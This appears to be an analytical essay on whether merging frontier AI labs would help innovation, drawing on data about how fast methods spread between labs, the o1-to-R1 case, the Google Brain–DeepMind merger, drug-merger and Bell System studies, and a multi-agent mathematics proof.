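where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. OpenAI concluded in 2020 that N should grow as C^0.73, so most extra compute would go into a bigger network. DeepMind found in 2022 that weights and data should grow equally, as C^0.5. With 100 times the compute, OpenAI's rule gives a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times the data, while DeepMind's gives ten times as much of each. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, on roughly the compute it had used for Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. The smaller model was better.

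OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" in January 2020, and DeepMind published "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" in March 2022. In the 26 months between the two papers, several labs, including DeepMind, trained models that were much too big for their data. DeepMind traced much of the error to OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, which didn't adjust to the length of each run. Nobody would have found this by reading OpenAI's curves, so somebody had to repeat the work in a slightly different way. The director of a consolidated program could easily have cancelled DeepMind's study as duplication, because OpenAI had already measured the same thing. Two teams inside one program could also have found the error, if the director had seen the point of funding the second study.

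Some ideas were not widely used until years after publication. OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint paper on human feedback on 12 June 2017, the same day the Transformer paper appeared, but they had tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI first used it in a widely used language model in January 2022. Anthropic followed three months later, and three of the 2017 paper's six authors (Jan Leike, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) have worked there. Mixture of experts was adopted less steadily. Raschka notes that Mistral released a model that used it in 2023, went back to ordinary networks, and returned to the method in December 2025.

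The memory-saving methods spread unevenly. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token while it writes, and for a long text this record fills much of a chip's memory. Google's grouped-query attention makes several attention heads share one record, and Meta used it in Llama 2 within two months. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses the record, and in DeepSeek's own tests it was more accurate than Google's method. Still, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI kept grouped-query attention in their 2025 open models. Latent attention is harder to implement, and those labs may have trusted their own tests more than a rival's.

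The linear attention that Alibaba and Moonshot now use came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, who published Gated DeltaNet in December 2024. Alibaba put it into an 80-billion-weight model nine months later. Moonshot's refinement sets a separate forgetting rate for each feature, whereas Alibaba's version used one rate for a whole attention head.

### What a shorter lag is worth

The median lag is 24 months for the seven methods published before 2022 and seven months for the nine published since. Part of this drop is an artifact of timing, because a method from 2024 that takes five years to catch on, as linear attention did, can't be in the table yet. But rivals clearly copy some methods quickly.

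The lag can be put in terms of compute. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year as methods improve. Mertens and colleagues get a similar pace: methods that all developers share cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between roughly early 2023 and late 2024. A lab that receives every method L months late therefore needs

3^(L/12)

times the compute of a lab that has them all at once. That is about 1.4 times for a lag of four months, 1.9 for seven and 3.6 for fourteen.

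So ending a seven-month lag would be worth at most a 1.9-fold increase in compute, compared with the 3.5-fold increase the leading American lab would get from pooled chips. The leader would gain less than 1.9-fold because it invents some of the methods itself. If its own staff produced half of all progress, it would gain about 1.4-fold, or a little under three months of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. Labs behind the leader would gain more but, as with pooled chips, the leader's gain matters most.

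### Two attempts to count

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, took methods from a survey of large language models and traced each one to the paper that first introduced it. They kept 26 innovations that were used in at least one of the ten largest publicly documented models as of June 2023 and whose original paper had at least one company author.

| Organisation | Innovations | Times the ten models adopted them | Adoptions per innovation |
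|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Google led because it produced more innovations, each about as popular as a rival's. Going by the employers listed on the papers, DeepMind produced another three, counting the human feedback paper it shared with OpenAI. Together, Google's labs account for 17 of the 26 innovations, or 65 percent.

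Cottier and colleagues themselves advise caution about this count. Three of Google's 14 innovations are parts of the one Transformer paper. Meta would have ranked above OpenAI if they had left out prompting a model with worked examples, which they credit to OpenAI. They dropped some methods because the inventor was unclear; one, weight decay, may go back to a Soviet mathematics paper of 1943. Four of the ten models came from Google or DeepMind, which may favour the company's own methods, and none came from OpenAI. Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023) contains the data behind this study, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

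Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote the papers behind nine of Google's 14 innovations, including the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, the forerunner of grouped-query attention. Those nine make up more than a third of the whole list. Google deserves credit for employing Shazeer and leaving room for odd ideas, but a total that depends so heavily on one person is weak evidence that a particular kind of organisation is inventive.

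Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, including those inherited from their predecessors, and recorded whether each came from a company or a university. When sorted by the main employer on each paper, his entries are spread much more evenly across organisations.

| Source | Entries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 |
| Universities | 7 |
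| Meta | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 5 |
| Microsoft | 3 |
| Nvidia | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Four smaller companies in China, Britain, Canada and Singapore | 1 each |

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 methods he lists for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own, and the same bias probably inflates Meta's total. Without the entries from those two companies, Google and the universities would each account for 28 percent of the remaining 25.

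The two studies disagree mostly because they count different things. Cottier and colleagues left out inventions that had only university authors, such as the Adam optimiser, so their figures can't show how much universities contributed. Barnett included them but left out everything after pretraining, where OpenAI has done some of its best-known work. He also counted many engineering tricks for spreading a training run over thousands of chips, which Nvidia and Microsoft are good at.

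### How many chips an invention needs

Barnett also estimated the compute used to develop each method. The experiments for latent attention took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, and those for Meta's multi-token prediction, the most compute-intensive method, took about 3.9 × 10^23. Berg and Ho estimated that Grok 3 took a thousand times that. A quarter of the 36 methods needed almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics faster and a researcher only has to check that the answers match, though this check often uses many chips for a short time.

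Barnett finds that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a regulator had limited researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. But the experiments get about 2.5 times bigger each year. If that trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

These figures weaken the claim that labs must pool their chips to find new methods. Even the smallest of the five big American labs could run hundreds of experiments of that size at once. A university or a start-up with a decent grant could run one, which is consistent with the seven university entries.

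One good reply is that Barnett counted only reported experiments, so he missed failed attempts and the larger tests that later showed a method works at full size. Another comes from Demis Hassabis, who says an idea may not hold in the main system unless a lab has tried it at a reasonable scale.

Epoch AI adds that the biggest inventions have come from labs with plenty of compute, whether or not the inventions strictly needed it. It credits modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to Google and OpenAI. That's true, but those labs could also pay for the best researchers, so the pattern doesn't show that compute was the cause. Epoch AI also mentions a reason to expect the opposite. A lab with few chips has more to gain from a risky method that saves compute, such as DeepSeek's latent attention, while a lab with a huge training run has more to lose if an untested method fails.

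### Did Google's labs make 90 percent of the breakthroughs?

Hassabis made a much stronger claim for Google in an April 2026 episode of the podcast 20VC, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*. According to a transcript on Versolexis, he said that Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind had produced "about 90% of the breakthroughs that underpin the modern AI industry" over roughly the past 15 years, and gave AlphaGo, reinforcement learning and the Transformer as examples. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) finds this broadly consistent with the academic record on foundational work, but treats the exact figure as a matter of interpretation and partly as self-promotion.

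Google's labs do not come close to 90 percent in any of the counts. They account for 65 percent of Cottier's list, which excludes purely academic work, and 19 percent of Barnett's. They also account for six of the sixteen methods in the first table, or 38 percent, counting the one DeepMind shared with OpenAI.

Hassabis could fairly answer that counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a better way of splitting words into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this with experiments on language model training. Among improvements that help equally at every scale, a handful nearly doubled efficiency or did better, and most gave less than 1.5 times. Long periods of small refinements separated a few big changes of architecture. One method that cuts compute tenfold is worth about nine that each cut it by a factor of 1.3, since 1.3^9 ≈ 10.6. If the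 list weighted the Transformer that heavily, Google's share would rise considerably.

At least four AI breakthroughs of the past 15 years came from outside Google's labs. AlexNet, which started the current boom in neural networks, came from the University of Toronto in 2012, attention came from Montréal, and scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI. For Google's share to be 90 percent, it would need 36 breakthroughs of similar importance. A share of about half, or somewhat more if the Transformer counts heavily, seems much more defensible, and is still far more than any rival's.

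Even if Hassabis were right, his claim would be odd evidence for a single research plan. He was counting the work of three groups together, and DeepMind ran largely independently of the rest of Google until it merged with Google Brain in 2023. The groups also published most of their work, so anyone could use it. A better argument for consolidation is that one rich owner can fund several separate groups for many years and let them follow their interests, as Google did.

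Hassabis also expects labs that can invent new algorithms to pull ahead over the next few years, because he thinks everyone has already got most of the value from existing ideas. In the same interview, he estimated that open-source developers take about six months to work out and rebuild a new idea, which is close to the median in the table. If he is right on both points, labs that invent new algorithms gain an advantage but have to renew it about twice a year.

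### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model best shows how much rival labs repeat and how much they add, because a competitor matched it quickly and then published how. Word of the project first leaked in November 2023, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that people much preferred o1-preview's answers to those of GPT-4o, the company's existing model, in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the new model to reason at length before answering. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training tasks or the scoring, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

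Outsiders had to guess at the rest of OpenAI's method for o1. CSET reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning examples written by people. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning might explain everything, though its writer had first believed that OpenAI scored every step during training and that the model compared possible next steps as it answered. Researchers trying to copy o1 on that earlier theory would have had to collect scores for individual steps, which is slow and expensive.

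DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. In a LessWrong discussion, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), one writer warned that the full o1 was already much better than the preview, and that models claiming to match the leaders had often disappointed people. Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months* (2025) reports that DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* gives R1's scores alongside those of the full o1, rather than the preview.

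| Test | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, harder school mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces, share of human programmers beaten | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 91.8% | 90.8% |

These gaps are too small to separate the two. The mathematics contest has only 30 questions, so 0.6 of a point is less than one answer.

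DeepSeek's method turned out to be simpler than most of the guesses. It began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned without any human examples of reasoning. The company took its V3 model, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for getting the answer right and for laying out its work in the required format. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

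advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so DeepSeek already had an important part of the method when OpenAI showed that the approach worked.

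R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, mostly English and Chinese, according to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To fix this, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again, with a reward for sticking to one language. It then had the model write many solutions, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 samples that included ordinary writing tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that simple rules do the scoring first because early reasoning skills are fragile, and that a neural network that predicts people's preferences can do it only once those skills are secure.

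OpenAI disputed how independent this was. BGR reported that OpenAI had told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek may have saved much of the work of developing general abilities. Such training would explain less about R1's reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek was one of several labs that repeated OpenAI's central discovery. Moonshot published its paper on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's, Raschka notes, so the two Chinese labs had spent the same months on much the same problem. Several other labs followed within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

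DeepSeek also improved on the original in ways that matter for speed. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses very roughly that o1 took ten times as many. More important, DeepSeek published the method and the weights. Many research groups then tried to understand and beat R1, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. *How far behind are open models?* finds from 17 benchmarks that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. By the time that analysis appeared, the gap had grown to eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

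A merged American program would have spared Google and Anthropic from rebuilding o1's method. If they had joined before November 2023, their researchers could also have worked on it with OpenAI's for the ten months before the announcement, which might have been more valuable than avoiding the duplication. But the merger wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek and Moonshot from repeating the work, and it wouldn't have produced an open recipe.

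An earlier case looks more wasteful. DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier system, but at first only outlined its method. A small academic team spent about seven months rebuilding the system from that outline. Their version, RoseTTAFold, scored 80 on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, though it may have used half the compute. The team published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. The team no doubt learned a lot, but they spent much of the seven months working out things DeepMind already knew.

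### What secrecy does to the record

Counts of inventions include only published ones, and some labs publish more than others. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about their methods. Barnett left out closed models altogether. Anthropic, one of the three leading American labs, appears in neither list, though its researchers have probably invented something useful.

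The bias probably favours Google, which published freely during the years when most of these methods appeared, and now favours the Chinese labs. If Google's labs had published all their innovations and other companies only half of theirs, counting the unpublished ones would raise the other companies' total in Cottier's list from nine to 18. Google's total would stay at 17, and its share would fall from 65 to 49 percent. Nobody knows what proportion the companies actually published.

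Credit can also go to the wrong lab when the first to find a method keeps it secret and another later finds and publishes it. This may already have happened with some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods, but there is no way to check.

Secrecy makes some lags look shorter than they were and others longer. R1 came four months after o1's announcement but fourteen months after the first leak, and OpenAI must have started earlier still. If Anthropic did rebuild the method in two weeks, the lag between frontier labs was far shorter than the one outsiders could see. The published record is a better guide to how ideas moved before about 2022 than to how they move now.

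### Whether ideas had to leave home

Google's lead in nearly every count of innovations gives some support to the view that a few rich organisations supply most of the ideas. Cottier and colleagues show that Google's labs also had the largest training runs for much of the 2010s, and OpenAI came second in inventions once it had caught up on compute. If this view is right, merging the top three or four American labs would bring together most of the inventors and lose only occasional contributions from organisations like Zhuiyi.

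The record of who used the ideas supports the opposite conclusion. In seven of the sixteen cases, the first organisation to use a method at scale was not the one that published it. Google adopted attention from Montréal and rotary position embedding from Zhuiyi. Meta was the first to use Google's grouped-query attention at scale, and DeepSeek was the first to do so with Meta's multi-token prediction. The Transformer is a mixed case, because Google used it in BERT in 2018 before OpenAI overtook Google in scaling it up.

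This doesn't prove that the ideas would have gone undeveloped where they originated. Google might have scaled up the Transformer eventually, and DeepSeek put latent attention straight into its own model. Nor does it show that rival companies are essential, since teams within a merged program could also share ideas. In the cases where a method moved, though, someone with a separate budget had disagreed with its inventors, or their managers, about its value. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could pursue the Transformer without Google's permission.

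Universities are the strongest evidence against the view that the key innovations came from a few rich suppliers. They produced the attention mechanism, a fifth of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue and, with Nvidia, the linear attention method that Alibaba adopted and Moonshot refined. But no university could have trained a frontier model, so they needed others to read their papers and pay for large-scale tests.

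All seven methods that moved between organisations did so through open publication. The merged programs that most advocates describe would be secret. Such a program could still read other groups' papers, but outsiders couldn't develop the ideas it neglected, so it would have to work out on its own which of them deserved more chips.

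## What happened when rival research groups were merged

No government has merged several frontier labs, but Google combined two of its own, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Economists have also followed thousands of drug projects and inventors through company takeovers, and they have studied the reverse case, the breakup of AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned Bell Labs.

### Why Google had two labs

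Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. Demis Hassabis and the other founders sold because they expected to need far more computing power, and the terms let them keep pursuing general AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ran DeepMind as a separate company, while Google kept its own team, Google Brain. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis On How The Goog Will Get Back* (2023), an interview with The Verge, Hassabis says Brain was closer to Google's products and the two cultures were "quite different". DeepMind used games to develop reinforcement learning, then turned to problems such as protein folding. Brain worked on translation, search ranking and software tools, and invented the Transformer, according to Google DeepMind.

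Brain and DeepMind also ran their research differently. *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams* quotes a former senior engineer who told WIRED that Brain's head, Jeff Dean, "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army".

For years before their merger, Google Brain and DeepMind mostly worked on different things. The overlap grew once both were training large language models, with Brain building LaMDA and PaLM while DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. Some of this work was duplicated, but the second effort wasn't wasted, because Chinchilla corrected the field's earlier scaling laws.

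### One model instead of two

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the labs under Hassabis. Pichai said that one focused team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). In a memo to staff, Hassabis promised greater speed and simpler decisions, and set up a single Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research (Google DeepMind, 2023). A year later, Pichai moved the company's other model-building teams into the same unit, according to *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024).

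Hassabis has since said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that even Google "didn't have enough compute to have two frontier projects", so it put its talent and chips into one, Gemini. He also told the 20VC podcast that people from around the company were now "pushing in one direction", The Next Web reported.

The gain from the chips alone was probably modest. If the two labs had equal shares, merging doubled the compute behind the main project. At fivefold annual growth, that saves

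ln(2) / ln(5) ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months. Hassabis also says that Google needed a year to 18 months to rebuild its internal systems so that new models could reach products such as Search quickly. That work delayed products more than research, but it shows how long reorganising a single company can take.

Google's position has gone up and down since then. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, did well enough to prompt an urgent response inside OpenAI. By August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab", blaming departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of chips. But in October Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, though only selected users had access to it at the time. In November it ranked the next release, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind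 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google was one merged lab throughout these swings, so the merger can't explain much of them. We also can't observe how Google would have done had it kept its labs apart. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about twice that in 2026, which would have helped two separate labs too. The merger apparently didn't stop Google from reaching the frontier, but it is hard to tell whether it sped Google up or slowed it down.

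### What the merged lab gave up

The clearest loss from the merger was the second line of language models, which it was meant to end. Google DeepMind still works on world models, protein structures and weather forecasting. Hassabis has also said that researchers are developing many new ideas he hopes to bring into Gemini's main branch, according to OODA Loop's *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI scaling, AGI timeline, robotics*. So one rich owner can merge two labs and keep several approaches, at least for three years.

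But there was tension over priorities. One outside software executive, quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), thought Google needed to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about directions such as world models. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management to become DeepMind's chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The same person therefore decides on unusual research ideas and has to ship the company's main product.

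Reinforcement learning was the old DeepMind's speciality, yet OpenAI, not Google, released the first reasoning model trained with it at large scale, 17 months after the merger. DeepMind might have missed this without the merger too. Still, David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has left to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value his company at $5 billion and that it has hired other DeepMind veterans. Dean left to found Discovery Loop, and told the New York Times that an independent company could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI in June, Tech Brew reports.

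Most of these people left about three years after the merger, when AI researchers everywhere were changing jobs for enormous sums, so the merger can't fairly be blamed for every departure. The cause is similarly unclear at Meta, which gathered its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. Yann LeCun announced that November that he was leaving, but he had been arguing against language models for years.

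### Drug projects after a takeover

The drug industry provides a much larger sample of mergers. Public databases track each drug through its trials even when its owner changes, so economists can check what the new owner did with it.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. It compared overlapping projects, whose new owner already had a drug for the same disease that worked by the same mechanism, with projects bought by companies without such a drug and projects that nobody bought. Before the takeovers, all three groups progressed at similar rates. Afterwards, an overlapping project was 23.4 percent less likely to show any development activity in a given year than a project whose buyer had no overlap.

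The effect appeared mostly where few competing drugs were on the market, which suggests that the buyers were protecting their profits. The owners apparently weren't just weeding out weak projects, because the effect was larger among companies that had only one drug. The buyers weren't mainly after the inventors either, since only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did didn't become more productive. Cunningham and her co-authors estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a future competitor.

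The study's main weakness is that companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug. Only 14 percent of the projects had a reported termination, so terminations usually had to be inferred from a long period without news. A company's motives are also hard to judge from outside.

In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study funded by the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) examined pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018 and found 240 that brought together projects targeting the same disease through the same mechanism. In 183 of them, at least one overlapping project stopped afterwards. The researchers found no clear technical or safety reason in 89 cases, and concluded that public information was usually not enough to determine why a project had ended.

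The figure of 183 has no comparison group, and drug projects often fail without a merger. If each of two overlapping projects had an even chance of stopping anyway, at least one would stop in 75 percent of deals, and 183 out of 240 is 76 percent. The 89 unexplained cases are more informative, though the companies may have had good reasons for some of them that they never published.

### Duplicates and different approaches

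A merger is supposed to end duplicate work, so whether closing a project is a loss depends on how similar it was to the one that continued. The acquired projects in the *Killer Acquisitions* data fall into three groups, each with a rough equivalent in AI.

| Overlap with the buyer's drugs | Share of acquired projects | Equivalent when two AI labs merge |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | 23% | Two similar networks trained on similar data |
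| Same disease, different mechanism | 27% | Two different methods for the same ability |
| Neither | 50% | A language model and a protein model |

Even the first group contains no exact duplicates, because the drugs are different molecules. Suppose each mechanism has a 30 percent chance of being right and, if it is, each molecule based on it has a 50 percent chance of being safe and effective. One molecule then has a 15 percent chance of success. Adding a second with the same mechanism raises the chance of at least one success to 22.5 percent, and adding one with a different mechanism raises it to 28 percent. Closing the near-duplicate lowers that chance by 7.5 points, compared with about 13 for closing the different approach.

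The 23.4 percent figure measures closures in the first group. Buyers may have closed projects in the second group too. Projects without a full overlap also slowed somewhat after a takeover, but the slowdown was no longer statistically significant after excluding those that shared only a disease. The European study left out the second group. So the best evidence covers the closures that a merger's supporters would mind least, and there is much less evidence on the closures that would reduce variety.

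*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compares European drug companies that merged, and their rivals, with similar companies that no merger affected. Within four years, patenting fell by more than 40 percent at the merged companies and by 25 percent at their rivals, according to *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023). The fall came mostly in fields where both merging companies had held patents. Cutting duplicated research could explain that, but not the fall at the rivals, which hadn't merged with anyone and probably had less reason to hurry. However, companies may merge because their research is already drying up, and matching them with similar companies only partly corrects for that.

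Haucap and Stiebale find that the vast majority of studies of mergers between competitors report large declines in innovation. However, when the hard-disk industry shrank from five makers to three, research spending, patents and new products rose at some of the companies, with mixed results at others. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, finds that drug mergers are associated with more drug launches. Launches matter more to patients than patents do, but the mergers may not have caused the extra launches, because companies like to buy drugs that already look promising.

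### What happens to the inventors

Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Do pharmaceutical acquisitions undermine innovation by disrupting human capital*, tracked inventors through more than 500 takeovers between 1988 and 2015 and compared them with similar inventors at companies that were not acquired.

After a takeover, inventors were 7 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting and 12 to 19 points more likely to move to another company. Those who moved produced about 30 percent fewer patents over the next three years, and those who stayed produced about 11 percent fewer. The most productive inventors are usually more likely than others to keep patenting, but they lost that advantage. Staff who worked with the buyer's researchers had only small, temporary drops in output, but they had been more productive to begin with. The patent records don't show whether somebody who stopped patenting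 had retired, become a manager or left the industry.

These figures give a rough idea of the total cost. Suppose that a takeover makes 12 of 100 inventors stop and 15 move, and the other 73 stay. The loss of output is about

12 + 15 × 0.30 + 73 × 0.11 ≈ 25 percent.

If the government merged every American lab, the 15 would have no rival to join. The loss would be about 22 percent if they stayed and did as well as the others, and about 35 percent if they gave up frontier research.

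A 35 percent loss means that the same human work takes about 1.5 times as long. In the earlier example, a merged lab with 3.5 times the chips fell behind only if its people took more than 1.7 times as long. So even a merger that was bad by drug-industry standards could leave the program ahead on a method everyone already agreed on. I would be wary of relying on the exact numbers, though, because patents are a crude measure and no study has measured AI researchers this way.

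### The Bell System in reverse

Until 1984 the Bell System had a near-monopoly on American telephone service and equipment, with more than 85 percent of local service and 82 percent of the equipment market. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and its work has won nine Nobel Prizes. A protected monopoly can therefore be very inventive, but it is harder to know what others would have invented without it.

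In 1956 an antitrust decree made Bell license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. The number of inventions building on Bell's patents rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telecommunications market, so outsiders probably saw little point in improving equipment they couldn't sell. The decree didn't split up any research group, so it is better evidence about sharing ideas than about merging labs.

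In 1984 the government separated Bell's local telephone companies from the rest of the company. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that patenting in Bell's fields then rose by 19 percent (margin of error 7 to 31 percent) relative to similar fields where Bell had not been active. Companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase. Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, but its number of important patents did not fall.

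The same study measured variety by counting how many of the Patent Office's narrow subgroups of inventions, such as different ways of laying out a data network, had at least one new patent each year. That number rose by 8.9 percent relative to the comparison fields.

The Bell breakup is limited as evidence because it opened the local networks, which rivals needed to reach customers, rather than splitting one research program into several. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. In AI, chips are the closest thing to those networks. If outsiders could still rent chips, a merged program would resemble Bell after 1984 more than Bell before it. If the program took every GPU, it would be closer to the old monopoly, and publishing its methods, as Bell had to do with its patents, might do little for outside AI researchers.

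### A merger with no rival left

Drug companies seem to have closed overlapping projects largely to protect their profits. A merged government program that sold nothing would lack that motive, so the 23.4 percent figure probably overstates how many projects it would close for this reason. It could still close projects for lack of money, as the American fusion program did.

Axios reports that several Google staff have publicly said they resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology. A state program would probably lose more people for the same reason, and secrecy rules might exclude some foreign researchers. None of them could continue their work at a rival American lab.

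Google's managers could also compare themselves with OpenAI and Anthropic. Everyone could see in August 2026 that Gemini was late, because two other companies had released better models, and Google changed its leadership that month. A single American program would have only the trailing Chinese models for comparison, so it could slow down a lot before anyone outside noticed.

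## Whether one lab's AI agents can replace rival labs

A merger that drives away good researchers does less harm if AI agents can do much of their work. One lab can now run thousands of copies of its best model at once, and its director could give each group of copies a different method to try. If the groups explored different ideas, one lab might search as widely as several labs do now.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

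The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D are that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

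OpenAI proved C and D in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the prize problems still open. The agents worked in groups whose members exchanged messages, ran code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff assigned A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so agents were working on opposite answers at the same time.

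The staff also tried easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (ν = 0). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that an Euler flow can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to take different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this help found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

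The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

OpenAI ran this effort much like a consolidated program with several teams. Within a week, its staff hedged between opposite answers, noticed an unexpected success, moved resources towards it and shared partial results. Groves, by contrast, took until 1944 to learn how useful Abelson's thermal diffusion could be.

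The result is weaker evidence that agents can supply the variety of ideas that several labs do. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many approaches the groups tried or how often they repeated each other's work. People also did much of the steering. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster writes that OpenAI first described the human input as very small, but that he learned during a call that a whole team had worked on the problem.

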